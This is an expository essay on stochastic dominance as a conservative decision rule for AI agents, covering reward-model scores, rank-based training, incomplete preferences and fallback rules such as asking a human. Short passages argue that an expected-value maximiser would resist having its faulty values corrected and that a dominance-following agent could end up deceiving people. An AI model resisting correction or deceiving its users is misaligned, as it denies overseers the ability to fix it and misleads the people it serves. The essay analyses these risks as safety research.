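# Stochastic Dominance as a Conservative Decision Rule for AI Agents

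## Expected value, rankings and stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce a result that good or better, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The comparison requires probabilities and a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, but not a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Economists developed the theory for cases where they could not observe the preferences of the people taking the risks. A related difficulty arises with AI agents, because designers may trust an agent's ranking of outcomes but distrust the numbers it assigns to them. This raises the question of whether such an agent can act on the ranking alone.

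The distrust of maximising expected value comes from its tendency to select overrated options. Suppose an agent scores every outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted total. An option can score high because it is good or because the scoring function overrates it, and the more options the agent searches, the more likely it is that an overrated one wins. A single wrong score can be enough to change the agent's choice. If a safe plan scores 10, and a fault in the function gives some bizarre outcome a score of a billion, then a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome is worth 1,000 and the agent drops the safe plan.

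A maximiser also has a reason to stop its developers from replacing its faulty function, because it would then pursue something else, which usually scores worse under the old one. Researchers call an agent corrigible when it does not resist people who correct it, retrain it or shut it down. By this argument, a plain maximiser of the wrong values would not be corrigible. The argument concerns idealised maximisers, and how closely trained systems resemble them is a separate question.

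### What expected value needs

An option's prospect is the probability distribution it gives over possible outcomes. The usual way to rank prospects is to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, and add the results. When the utilities match some independent measure of how good the outcomes are, this sum is the option's expected value.

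The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If death has a utility of −100, partial relief +90 and a full cure +100, then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug A has an expected utility of 90, so Jill should prescribe it.

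That verdict depends on more than the order of the outcomes. If partial relief scored −10, with death still ranked lowest and the full cure highest, drug A would have an expected value of −10 and drug B would have 0. To maximize expected value, Jill would then have to gamble with the patient's life, even though the ranking is the same. Expected value therefore requires cardinal values, which measure how much better one outcome is than another, rather than ordinal values, which give only the order.

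The standard foundation for cardinal utilities is a set of axioms due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, but the axioms do not determine which one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an outcome with twice the welfare need not have twice the utility; any increasing function of welfare would fit. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) points out that even if all that matters is saving lives and every life counts the same, the axioms do not require a person to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 chance of saving 10.

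One can instead take the numbers from ethics, say by counting lives, and require the agent to maximise their expectation directly. Tarsney reports a general consensus that the traditional long-run arguments for this policy fail. They rely on the claim that a maximiser almost certainly comes out ahead over an endless series of independent gambles, and no agent faces such a series. The numbers are therefore contestable even before anyone tries to program them into a machine.

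### Dominance state by state, and dominance in probability

Some options can be compared without assigning numbers to probabilities or outcomes. One option statewise dominates another when it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. For example, a lottery ticket that pays an extra dollar when it wins statewise dominates an otherwise identical ticket.

Statewise dominance is rare, though, and it doesn't settle some cases that look just as clear. In Tarsney's example, someone is about to flip a fair coin and offers a choice of two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails. The Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads.

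| | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the coin lands heads | $1 | $0 |
| Payoff if the coin lands tails | $0 | $2 |
| Chance of at least $0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least $2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither ticket statewise dominates the other, since each does better on one side of the coin. In the lower rows, however, the Tails ticket is never behind and is once ahead. That is stochastic dominance. In symbols, A stochastically dominates B when

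P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every outcome x, and P(A ≥ x) > P(B ≥ x) for at least one x.

Here "A ≥ x" means that option A turns out at least as well as x, so x can be a sum of money or a place in a ranking. Textbooks usually state the condition in terms of cumulative probability, the chance of getting x or less, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* does. If F(x) is this probability for the dominating option and G(x) is the probability for the other, the condition is that F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. The dominating option has the lower cumulative probability because a smaller chance of getting x or less means a larger chance of getting more than x.

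If the $2 prize were raised to $2 million, the chances in the table would stay the same. Stochastic dominance ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so it leaves many pairs of options unranked. For example, neither the Tails ticket nor a sure $1 dominates the other, because the sure dollar is more likely to deliver at least $1 and the Tails ticket is more likely to deliver at least $2. The same is true of Jill's drugs A and B. Drug A is certain to bring at least partial relief, which drug B brings only half the time, but drug B has a 50% chance of a full cure and drug A has none. All three drugs are therefore undominated options, meaning that no available alternative stochastically dominates them. A rule that considers only dominance doesn't rule out drug B, even though almost anyone would object to it.

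### Why the exact numbers stop mattering

Stochastic dominance can compare options without cardinal values because of a standard theorem. One option stochastically dominates another exactly when it has higher expected utility under every increasing utility function, where "increasing" means only that better outcomes get higher numbers.

To see why, list the outcomes from worst to best as x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and think of utility as a staircase. Everyone gets at least u(x₀). With probability P(A ≥ x₁) the agent also climbs the first step, which is worth u(x₁) − u(x₀), and with probability P(A ≥ x₂) it climbs the next one. Expected utility is therefore

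EU(A) = u(x₀) + [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] × P(A ≥ x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] × P(A ≥ x₂) + …

Every step has a positive height because u is increasing. If A is at least as likely as B to reach each step, and more likely to reach one of them, A has the higher expected utility. The two tickets differ only in their probability of reaching the last step, so the Tails ticket's expected utility is higher by half of u($2) − u($1), which is positive for any increasing u.

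One utility function is enough to prove the converse. Suppose A does not dominate B because B has a better chance of reaching some level of outcome. Let utility be 0 below that level and 1 at or above it. Expected utility then equals the chance of reaching the level, so B has the higher expected utility. The function is flat except at the step, but giving it a very slight slope makes it strictly increasing without changing the result. MIT OpenCourseWare proves the converse with the same kind of step function.

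If an agent's ranking of outcomes can be trusted but the numbers it assigns to them cannot, correcting the numbers will never overturn a dominance verdict, as long as the ranking and the probabilities stay the same. An error in the ranking, such as placing a terrible outcome above a good one, makes the agent's dominance comparisons go wrong along with its expected values.

*Riskiness*, a set of notes on the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, explains why economists wanted the theorem. An analyst can observe the probabilities of different returns but not anybody's utility, and would like to know which prospects every reasonable investor would prefer. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) traces the principle to a 1962 article by James Quirk and Rubin Saposnik. *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969)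 brought it to a wide readership in the *American Economic Review*, the same year that Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy independently published similar work. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, uses of the idea go back to 1932, but it spread through economics and finance and into fields such as agriculture and marketing only from 1969–1970.

These economists also studied second-order dominance, which requires agreement only among risk-averse people, whose utility rises more and more slowly as outcomes improve. It therefore ranks more pairs than first-order dominance does. Here, "stochastic dominance" without a qualifier means the first-order relation defined above.

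### Rearranging the states

A second theorem connects stochastic dominance to statewise dominance. If we switch the Tails ticket's payoffs so that it pays $2 on heads and nothing on tails, each payoff keeps the same probability because the coin is fair. The switched ticket pays more than the Heads ticket on heads and the same on tails, so it statewise dominates that ticket.

The same method works whenever real numbers can represent the outcomes. We can divide the possibilities into equally likely states, as finely as necessary, then sort each option's payoffs from worst to best and pair them in that order. If one option stochastically dominates the other, it is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one.

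Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, takes this to be the real source of the principle's appeal. The principle combines two ideas that most decision theorists already accept: an option that is certain to turn out at least as well is at least as good, and two prospects with the same probabilities over outcomes are equally good. Rearrangement links these ideas, since the Tails ticket is as good as its switched version, which is better than the Heads ticket.

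Russell also shows that the link between stochastic and statewise dominance can fail when some outcomes are neither better, worse, nor equal to each other. Inga wants good espresso and a quiet room, and she regards neither as better than the other nor as exactly equal. One café, the Percolator, gives her both with probability 2/3 and is closed with probability 1/3, which is the worst outcome for her. The other, Quixote's, gives her both, only the coffee, or only the quiet, with probability 1/3 each. When the cafés are compared outcome by outcome, the Percolator appears to stochastically dominate. It has the better chance of providing both goods, and the same 2/3 chance of an outcome at least as good as coffee alone, or as quiet alone. Yet no rearrangement of outcomes across states could make it statewise dominant, because it has a 1/3 chance of the worst outcome and Quixote's has none.

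Testing sets of outcomes as well as single outcomes fixes this problem. A set counts as a threshold if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. "At least coffee or at least quiet" is a threshold in this sense. Quixote's is certain to meet it, but the Percolator meets it only two times in three, so the Percolator does not dominate after all. When real numbers can represent the ranking, the two tests always agree, and testing single outcomes is enough. The difference matters for an agent with incomplete preferences. For some pairs of outcomes, such an agent neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them as exactly equal, and a small improvement to one does not settle the choice.

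### Why choosing a dominated option seems irrational

If an agent should never choose a statewise dominated option, and only the probabilities of outcomes matter, then it should never choose a stochastically dominated option either. Someone might object to the second premise because winning on heads feels better than winning on tails. Tarsney replies that such a preference belongs in the description of the outcomes. "Nothing, with a Heads ticket" would then rank above "nothing, with a Tails ticket", so the Tails ticket would no longer dominate.

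Tarsney also argues, more informally, that nothing could justify choosing a dominated option. Whatever good outcome might recommend it, the other option is at least as likely to do at least that well, and the dominated option is at least as likely to do at least as badly as any outcome that might count against the other. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory Without Representation Theorems*, goes further and treats dominance as the most basic preference that rationality requires, building the rest of a decision theory on it.

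Theories that disagree about much else accept the prohibition on dominated choices. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, from 1982, and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility, from 2013, both give up axioms of expected utility theory to allow more kinds of caution about risk. In terms of the staircase, they apply a distorting function to the probability of climbing each step before adding up. A cautious agent might treat a 0.5 chance of the next step as if it were 0.25. As long as the function is increasing, the option with the better chance at every step still ranks higher. Prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, originally distorted the probability of each outcome separately, and this allowed dominated choices. Tarsney notes that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 cumulative version replaced it largely for that reason.

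Causal and evidential decision theorists also accept the prohibition on choosing stochastically dominated options, but they apply it to different probabilities. Causal theorists use the probability that an act would cause an outcome, while evidential theorists use the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. When an act is evidence for something it cannot cause, each side may therefore recommend an option that is dominated under the other's probabilities.

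The serious dissent concerns incomplete preferences. Francis and Gustafsson describe a person who has no preference between a career as a lawyer and a career as a poet, and whom an extra dollar of salary would not sway. A coin will decide the career, under one of two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened gamble | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

The sweetened gamble stochastically dominates the plain one because it offers the same chances of the same careers, with a dollar added. But however the coin lands, the person will not prefer its result to the one the plain gamble would have given. Several philosophers conclude that taking the plain gamble is permissible, since no one has to prefer a gamble whose result they are certain not to prefer.

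One argument for this permissive view is that people may defer to what they would think with full information. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a simpler pair of gambles. One pays the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, and the other does the reverse. A person choosing between them knows in advance that they will not be indifferent between the results once the coin has landed, yet they should be indifferent before the toss. So a person cannot adopt every attitude that their informed self is sure to hold, and defenders of the permissive view need a reason to treat "not preferring" differently from other attitudes.

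They add that the person does care about pay and fulfilment separately, even without an exchange rate between them. The gambles offer equal fulfilment across the two sides of the coin, and the sweetened one pays more. This seems the better account of the case, because the extra dollar is a reason to take the sweetened gamble without reducing fulfilment, and there is no reason on the other side. The dispute arises only if incomplete preferences are rational, which Francis and Gustafsson think is far from clear.

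### From a prohibition to a complete theory

Everything so far supports the modest claim that an option is permissible only if no available option stochastically dominates it. Tarsney defends the much stronger claim that an option is permissible if and only if no available option dominates it. On this view, no further requirement of rationality applies to choices under risk. In a later version of *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney calls the view "radically revisionary" and lists only one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski, in 2011.

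When expected values are finite, a dominating option has the higher expected value, so an agent that maximises expected value never picks a dominated option. An agent that follows the strong claim may pick many options that the maximiser would reject. It may choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000, or even a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving 1,000 for certain. When expected values are infinite, dominance can instead rule out options that expected value maximisation allows. For example, if a gamble has infinite expected value, adding a dollar to every prize creates a gamble that dominates it but has the same infinite expected value.

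For a single choice between two options, stochastic dominance leaves an agent as free as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do. Tarsney points out that, given a fixed ranking of payoffs, the axioms allow a person to prefer one option exactly when the other does not dominate it. The axioms also require consistency across choices, since one utility function has to account for all of them. An agent bound only by dominance could take large risks in the morning and refuse small ones in the afternoon.

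The strong claim therefore allows Jill to prescribe drug B if her choice is considered in isolation. Tarsney defends the claim by arguing that hardly any choice should be considered that way. An agent that cares about the total value in the world is also unsure how much value there is elsewhere, whatever it does, and this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise would not.

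## Acting when only the ranking of outcomes is trusted

Tarsney's defence takes the agent's probabilities and its ranking of outcomes as given. An AI agent learns both in training, along with any numerical values it assigns to the outcomes, and any of these can be wrong. Dominance protects the agent only against errors in the numerical values.

### Three outcomes and one doubtful number

Suppose an agent's actions can lead to a bad outcome worth 0, a fair one worth v, or a good one worth 10, where v is between 0 and 10. Its designers are sure of this ranking but not of the value of v. The agent can choose the fair outcome for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of the good and bad outcomes. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. An agent that maximises expected value takes the fair outcome if v is 6 but gambles if v is 4, so a two-point error in v can change its choice.

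Stochastic dominance doesn't settle this choice for any v, because the sure thing is more likely to give at least a fair outcome (probability 1 against 0.5) and the gamble is more likely to give a good one (0.5 against 0).

If the gamble's possible outcomes are good and fair instead of good and bad, its expected value becomes 5 + v/2, which is more than v whenever v is below 10. The new gamble guarantees at least a fair outcome, as the sure thing does, and also has a 50% chance of a good one, so it dominates the sure thing. Someone who thinks the fair outcome is nearly worthless and someone who thinks it is nearly as good as the best one should both take the gamble.

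The agent therefore never acts on a value of v that might be wrong. But the first choice remains undecided even if the designers are confident that v is about 9, so the agent needs another rule to make it.

### What a reward model's scores measure

For language models, the doubtful numbers usually come from a reward model, a second model that scores answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit the scores to these choices. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, set out as background to their own method. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

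P(people prefer y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Only differences between scores matter, since adding 100 to both leaves the prediction the same. A difference of 1 means people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. For rankings of several answers, the related Plackett–Luce model assumes that a rater chooses the best answer first, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e raised to its score.

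The gap between two scores therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. If 95% of raters prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, the gap is about 2.9. If one of two medical answers recommends a fatal dose, and only 60% of raters notice and choose the other, the gap is about 0.4. An agent that adds up expected reward would treat correcting the spelling mistake as about seven times as important as avoiding the fatal dose. A rank-only rule avoids this kind of error because both pairs are ranked correctly.

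### Training on ranks

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ranks instead of raw scores. For each prompt, they sampled 100 answers from the base model, meaning the model before this stage of training. They then rewarded each new answer with the share of those 100 that it outscored, counting ties as half. An answer that outscores 80 of them gets 0.8, whatever the margins. Doubling every raw score or stretching the top of the scale does not change which answers score higher, so the reward stays the same. The shares are estimates, but by the paper's error bound there is a 95% chance that all of them are within about 0.14 of their true values.

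The raw scores predicted rank poorly. Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for ten prompts about helpfulness, and for most prompts the points fell well away from a straight line, by an amount that varied by prompt. The same gap in score could therefore correspond to very different gaps in rank, depending on the prompt.

They then rewarded the model for high-ranking answers while penalising it for drifting from the base model. Maximising the average rank is the same as maximising the win rate, the chance that the trained model's answer beats one from the base model. With a larger reward model as judge, their method achieved higher win rates for the same amount of drift than training on raw scores and several rival methods, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. On summarisation it matched the best of them. Win rate depends only on ranks, so a method that trains on ranks has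 an advantage on this measure.

Training on ranks is also different from choosing by dominance. A share between 0 and 1 is still a number, and averaging such numbers trades one outcome against another. If the three outcomes above are three grades of answer, the sure fair answer has a higher average rank than the even gamble exactly when the base model gives bad answers more often than good ones:

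| Base model's answers | Rank of a fair answer | Average rank of the good-or-bad gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 60% bad, 30% fair, 10% good | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 10% bad, 30% fair, 60% good | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The value of v now depends on what the base model happens to produce instead of on the reward model's scale. Balashankar and colleagues also deliberately rescale the ranks, stretching the top of the scale when users will sample several answers and keep the best, and the bottom when attackers may keep trying until the model gives a harmful answer. Each choice of scale reintroduces magnitudes, this time chosen by the designer. But under any increasing scale, a mix of answers that stochastically dominates another never has the lower average.

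In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) recommend targeting expected reward rather than ranks, particularly where the scores come from written rubrics and the numbers are meaningful in themselves. They point out that an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives malicious instructions might win every comparison against one that gives the instructions outright, and still be unacceptably dangerous.

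The ideal policy under a drift penalty depends heavily on the exact reward values. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, that answer's weight before rescaling is too large by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the resulting loss grows exponentially with the error, and also as the penalty gets weaker. If the policy uses only ranks, even a very large error can move an answer no higher than first place, though that may be harmful enough.

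They also found that a method can ignore magnitudes and lose very little expected reward. They measured how much expected reward several methods gained for a given amount of drift, on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came closest to the theoretical limit, while three standard training methods fell well short. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. But it chooses among finished answers rather than gambles, and magnitudes are hardest to do without when choosing between gambles.

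### Errors in the ranking

Haldar and colleagues trained models directly on ranked lists of five answers. They proved that, under certain conditions, the reward learned at the optimum never reverses the underlying order of preference. Two versions of their method beat earlier ranked-list methods on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In these experiments, another reward model scored and sorted the answers, and the method also preserves any mistakes in that order.

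If raters cannot check a claim and prefer a confident invention to an honest "I don't know", the reward model learns to rank the invention higher. Consider an agent that can either always admit ignorance or admit it half the time and invent an answer otherwise. The second policy never does worse under the learned ranking and does better half the time, so it stochastically dominates the first. An expected-value maximiser would make the same mistake. The danger specific to dominance is that its recommendations look safe, because no change to the sizes of the rewards that preserves their ranking can overturn them. If a designer let the agent act without asking whenever one option dominates, the agent would deceive people in this case.

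A wildly inflated score often involves this kind of error too. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of a bizarre outcome, wrongly scored at a billion, outweighed a safe plan worth 10. If the alternative plan otherwise achieves nothing, it does not dominate the safe plan, which is far more likely to produce something worth at least 10. But if the alternative is identical to the safe plan except for a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the bizarre outcome, it does dominate, because the agent ranks that outcome at the top. This does no harm if the outcome is in fact only slightly better than the safe plan's result, but if the outcome is terrible, the agent has chosen a worse plan by following the rule.

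Discarding the sizes of the scores also discards evidence of how reliable the ranking is. If 55% of raters prefer the deceptive answer, the Bradley–Terry gap is only 0.2, which suggests that the order is shaky, but the ranking records only that the deceptive answer won. Haldar and colleagues used the gaps when they prepared their data, keeping only lists in which neighbouring answers had clearly different scores. An agent could similarly treat close pairs as unranked. That would help with scattered mistakes but not with shared ones. If the deceptive answer fools 90% of raters, the gap is 2.2 and the order looks reliable. Combining several reward models has the same limitation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that it removes errors that cancel out on average but leaves those the models share.

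### Errors in the probabilities

In the three-outcome example, the gamble between good and fair dominates the sure fair outcome. Suppose the agent has overlooked a 1% chance of the bad outcome, so that the true chances are 50% good, 49% fair and 1% bad. The gamble then has only a 99% chance of turning out at least fair, so it no longer dominates, and the agent was wrong to treat it as an improvement with no added risk.

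Whether that matters depends on the values. With v at 6, the gamble's true expected value is 7.94, still well above 6. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of 0, it would be about −2. A maximiser that overlooked the 1% chance would take the gamble too, so neither rule protects against this mistake.

When values are bounded, a small error in a probability changes expected value only slightly, but it can create or destroy dominance, which has to hold at every level of outcome. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its current plan has a one-in-a-million chance of the best possible outcome. A plan that is better in every other way cannot dominate the current one unless it offers at least the same chance of that outcome. An agent that relies on dominance therefore needs good estimates of the probabilities of rare extremes, which are usually the hardest to estimate.

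### Outcomes that are only partly ranked

An agent that leaves close pairs unranked has incomplete preferences. People seem to have them too. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports experiments in which many of the choices that violated standard expected utility theory were also inconsistent with flexible models that assume a complete ranking. The experimenters attribute some of these choices to an inability to rank the alternatives.

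The case of Inga's cafés showed that checking outcomes one at a time can go wrong when some of them are unranked. The repaired definition tests the thresholds described earlier, which mathematicians call upward-closed sets. Option A stochastically dominates option B when

P(A in U) ≥ P(B in U) for every upward-closed set U, with > for at least one.

Russell proves that when each option has finitely or countably many possible outcomes, A is at least as good as B by this test exactly when their outcomes can be paired up, with all probabilities kept the same, so that A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every pair. In other cases, the test can fail to identify the better option. Russell imagines Lexy, who cares about love and money but prefers any extra amount of love to any sum of money. The amount of love she gets is random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nothing she does affects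 it. She sees a $100 bill on the ground. Every upward-closed set of outcomes has the same probability whether or not she picks it up, so the test treats the two options as equally good, even though picking it up would make her $100 richer without changing how much love she gets. Russell therefore defines dominance by the pairing itself. An agent that works with a finite list of outcomes doesn't face this problem.

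Utility functions can also describe partial rankings. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the standard axioms for preferences over gambles but dropped the requirement that every pair be comparable. They showed that such preferences correspond to a set of utility functions. The agent finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. If the set contains a single function, the agent maximises expected utility. If it contains every function that respects the ranking of outcomes, the agent compares gambles by stochastic dominance.

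The designers' knowledge can also fall between these extremes. If they know only that v is at least 6, every remaining utility function favours the sure fair outcome over the even gamble between good and bad, so the agent can take it without knowing v exactly. *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete* extends stochastic dominance in this way, narrowing the set of utility functions with assumptions such as risk aversion or a known preference between two particular gambles. Each added assumption settles more choices, but it is also a claim about magnitudes that could be wrong.

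### Opaque sweetening

The earlier choice between gambles on a career as a lawyer or a poet is a version of opaque sweetening, a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010. A simpler version improves only one of the prizes. An agent has no preference between A and B, and A+ is a slightly improved A, which the agent prefers to A but not to B. A fair coin decides what is in two closed boxes. The left box holds A on heads and B on tails, and the right box holds B on heads and A+ on tails. The table gives each box's chance of landing in each upward-closed set:

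| Set of outcomes | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or A+ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A+ or B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, A+ or B | 1 | 1 |

For every outcome, the right box offers at least as high a chance of getting something at least as good, so it dominates. Its expected utility is higher by half of u(A+) − u(A) under every utility function that ranks A+ above A. But as with the careers, the agent knows that it will not prefer the right box's contents once the coin has landed. On heads, the right box holds B and the left holds A. On tails, the right box holds A+ and the left holds B.

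Hare leans towards prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences. This requires the agent to take the right box. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reaches the same conclusion by applying stochastic dominance even to outcomes that cannot be compared.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield disagree in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They hold that an option is permissible if, in every possible state, its result is no worse than that of any alternative, and either box passes this test. They contrast the puzzle with a choice between one closed box and the same box plus a dollar, where taking the dollar is required because it is better however the coin landed. With two boxes, the chances of each outcome may be the same, but the agent never gets a result it prefers.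 In their view, then, the probabilities of outcomes don't alone determine what an agent may do.

They also attack one of Hare's arguments, which is that the extra dollar in his version of the puzzle is a reason to take the right box and nothing is a reason to take the left. In their counterexample, a charity offers someone whose house has burnt down a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop:

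| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit-shop voucher + suit + $1 | Casual voucher + $1 |
| Left box | Casual voucher + suit | Suit-shop voucher |

Counted separately, each voucher is as likely to be in one box as in the other, and so is the suit, while only the right box has the dollar. But the person values a casual voucher together with a suit far more than any other possible result, and only the left box can provide both, so they should take the left box. The example shows that reasons cannot always be split up by item. It doesn't count against stochastic dominance, because the left box has the better chance of the best outcome, so the right box does not dominate it.

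Francis and Gustafsson defend the dominance verdict with an argument that does not split outcomes into items. Let C be something worse than both A and B in every respect. If A is an apple and B an orange, C could be poison. An agent should not care whether a fair coin gives it the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

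| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A | B | C |
| Second gamble | C | B | A |
| Third gamble | B | C | A |
| Fourth gamble | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping C with A or B across two states. The agent should be indifferent to each swap, so it should be indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both give C in state 3, so that state can be ignored. The agent should therefore also be indifferent between A in state 1 with B in state 2, and B in state 1 with A in state 2, even though it cannot rank A against B. Replacing A with A+ in one of these gambles then makes it better than the other, as dominance implies.

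The argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that an agent can ignore states in which two gambles give the same result. Some theories of risk reject the second assumption. But to permit taking the left box, Bales and colleagues would have to reject one of these assumptions or deny that an agent should be indifferent to swapping an apple and poison across the two sides of a fair coin, and either would be a serious drawback.

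Bales and colleagues also find plausible a stronger principle that requires an agent to choose an option that is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson show that a principle of this kind produces a cycle. The cycle appears with three gambles over three equally likely states. The first gamble yields A+, B and A in states 1, 2 and 3; the second yields A, A+ and B; and the third yields B, A and A+. The first is better than the second in state 1 and no worse in the other states. The second is better than the third in the same way in state 2, and the third is better than the first in state 3. Stochastic dominance avoids the cycle because all three gambles give the same chances of the same outcomes, so it ranks them as equally good. The objection also doesn't apply to the weaker principle, which only permits the agent to take either box.

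Others blame the incomplete preferences themselves. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, start from the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. They show that, if some outcomes are incomparable, this principle conflicts with a weak requirement to favour gambles that improve some people's prospects and leave everyone else's equally good, and they take this as an argument against incomparability. Francis and Gustafsson would reject the principle instead. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first job against either outcome of the gamble, yet prefer it to the gamble, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days.

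## What the agent does when no option dominates

Even if everyone agreed on which gambles dominate which, an agent would still have to choose when no option dominates, and doing nothing is one of its choices. The agent's caution depends mostly on the rule its designers add for these cases.

### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server. Tomorrow the server will be down, slow or fast, in ascending order of preference. The agent can leave the software alone, install a small patch, rewrite the software, or install an outdated patch:

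| | Down | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Small patch | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Rewrite | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Outdated patch | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The small patch dominates leaving the software alone, because it has the same 90% chance of avoiding an outage and a better chance of a fast server. It also dominates the outdated patch. Nothing dominates the rewrite, because it has the best chance of a fast server. But the rewrite doesn't dominate the small patch, because it is twice as likely to bring the server down.

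A permissive rule lets the agent choose any undominated option, so here it may install the small patch or rewrite the software. A default-keeping rule lets the agent depart from a fixed default only for an option that stochastically dominates the default. If the default is to leave the software alone, the agent installs the small patch, or does nothing if the patch is unavailable. An asking rule makes the agent hand the choice to a human when no option dominates all the others. Neither the small patch nor the rewrite dominates the other, so the agent asks. If the rewrite were unavailable, all three rules would lead to the small patch.

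The default-keeping rule can also fail to single out one option, because several options may dominate the default without dominating each other. The agent can discard any option that is dominated by another, but it needs some other way to choose among the rest.

An agent that asks a human what to do also needs a default to follow until the answer arrives, which could take a week. Formal models of asking, such as the one in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), usually assume that only the human knows what the agent should pursue.

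### Why the permissive rule is not cautious

Under the permissive rule, which *Exceeding Expectations* defends, an agent may give up saving 1,000 lives for certain in favour of a gamble with a 1% chance of saving 1,001 and a 99% chance of saving nobody.

The designers also have to decide how the agent picks among the options that the rule permits. If it takes the one with the highest expected score, it will choose exactly what a plain maximiser would, because that option is never dominated when expected values are finite. Faults in the scoring function would then affect both agents equally. In the server example, a function that scores "down" at 0, "slow" at 1 and "fast" at 10 gives the rewrite an expected score of 8 and the small patch 5.4, so the agent would rewrite the software even if an outage would ruin the company.

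Picking at random would keep the agent from choosing an option because a faulty score overrates it. It would also give the agent an even chance of rewriting the software. If many of the undominated options were reckless, a random choice would usually be reckless too.

Sempere, in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to replace expected value with dominance altogether, but would keep dominance as a backup for options whose expected values are infinite. This policy is reasonable for someone who trusts their own values, but it would do little for an agent with doubtful scores, because nearly all of its choices would still depend on those scores.

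### Keeping a default

The default-keeping rule has a precedent in economics. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) tried to formalize Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley dropped the assumption that people can compare every pair of options and added an inertia assumption, that a person gives up the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it. *Knightian decision theory. I*, the version published in 2002, sets out three ways of making inertia precise and defends it as rational.

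In Bewley's theory, a person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability distribution they consider. The default-keeping rule has the same structure, except that the probabilities are fixed and the option must have higher expected utility for every increasing utility function. Designers could combine the two by requiring higher expected utility for every such function under every distribution in a set. That would give the agent some protection against errors in its probabilities, which dominance alone does not, but the agent would leave its default even less often.

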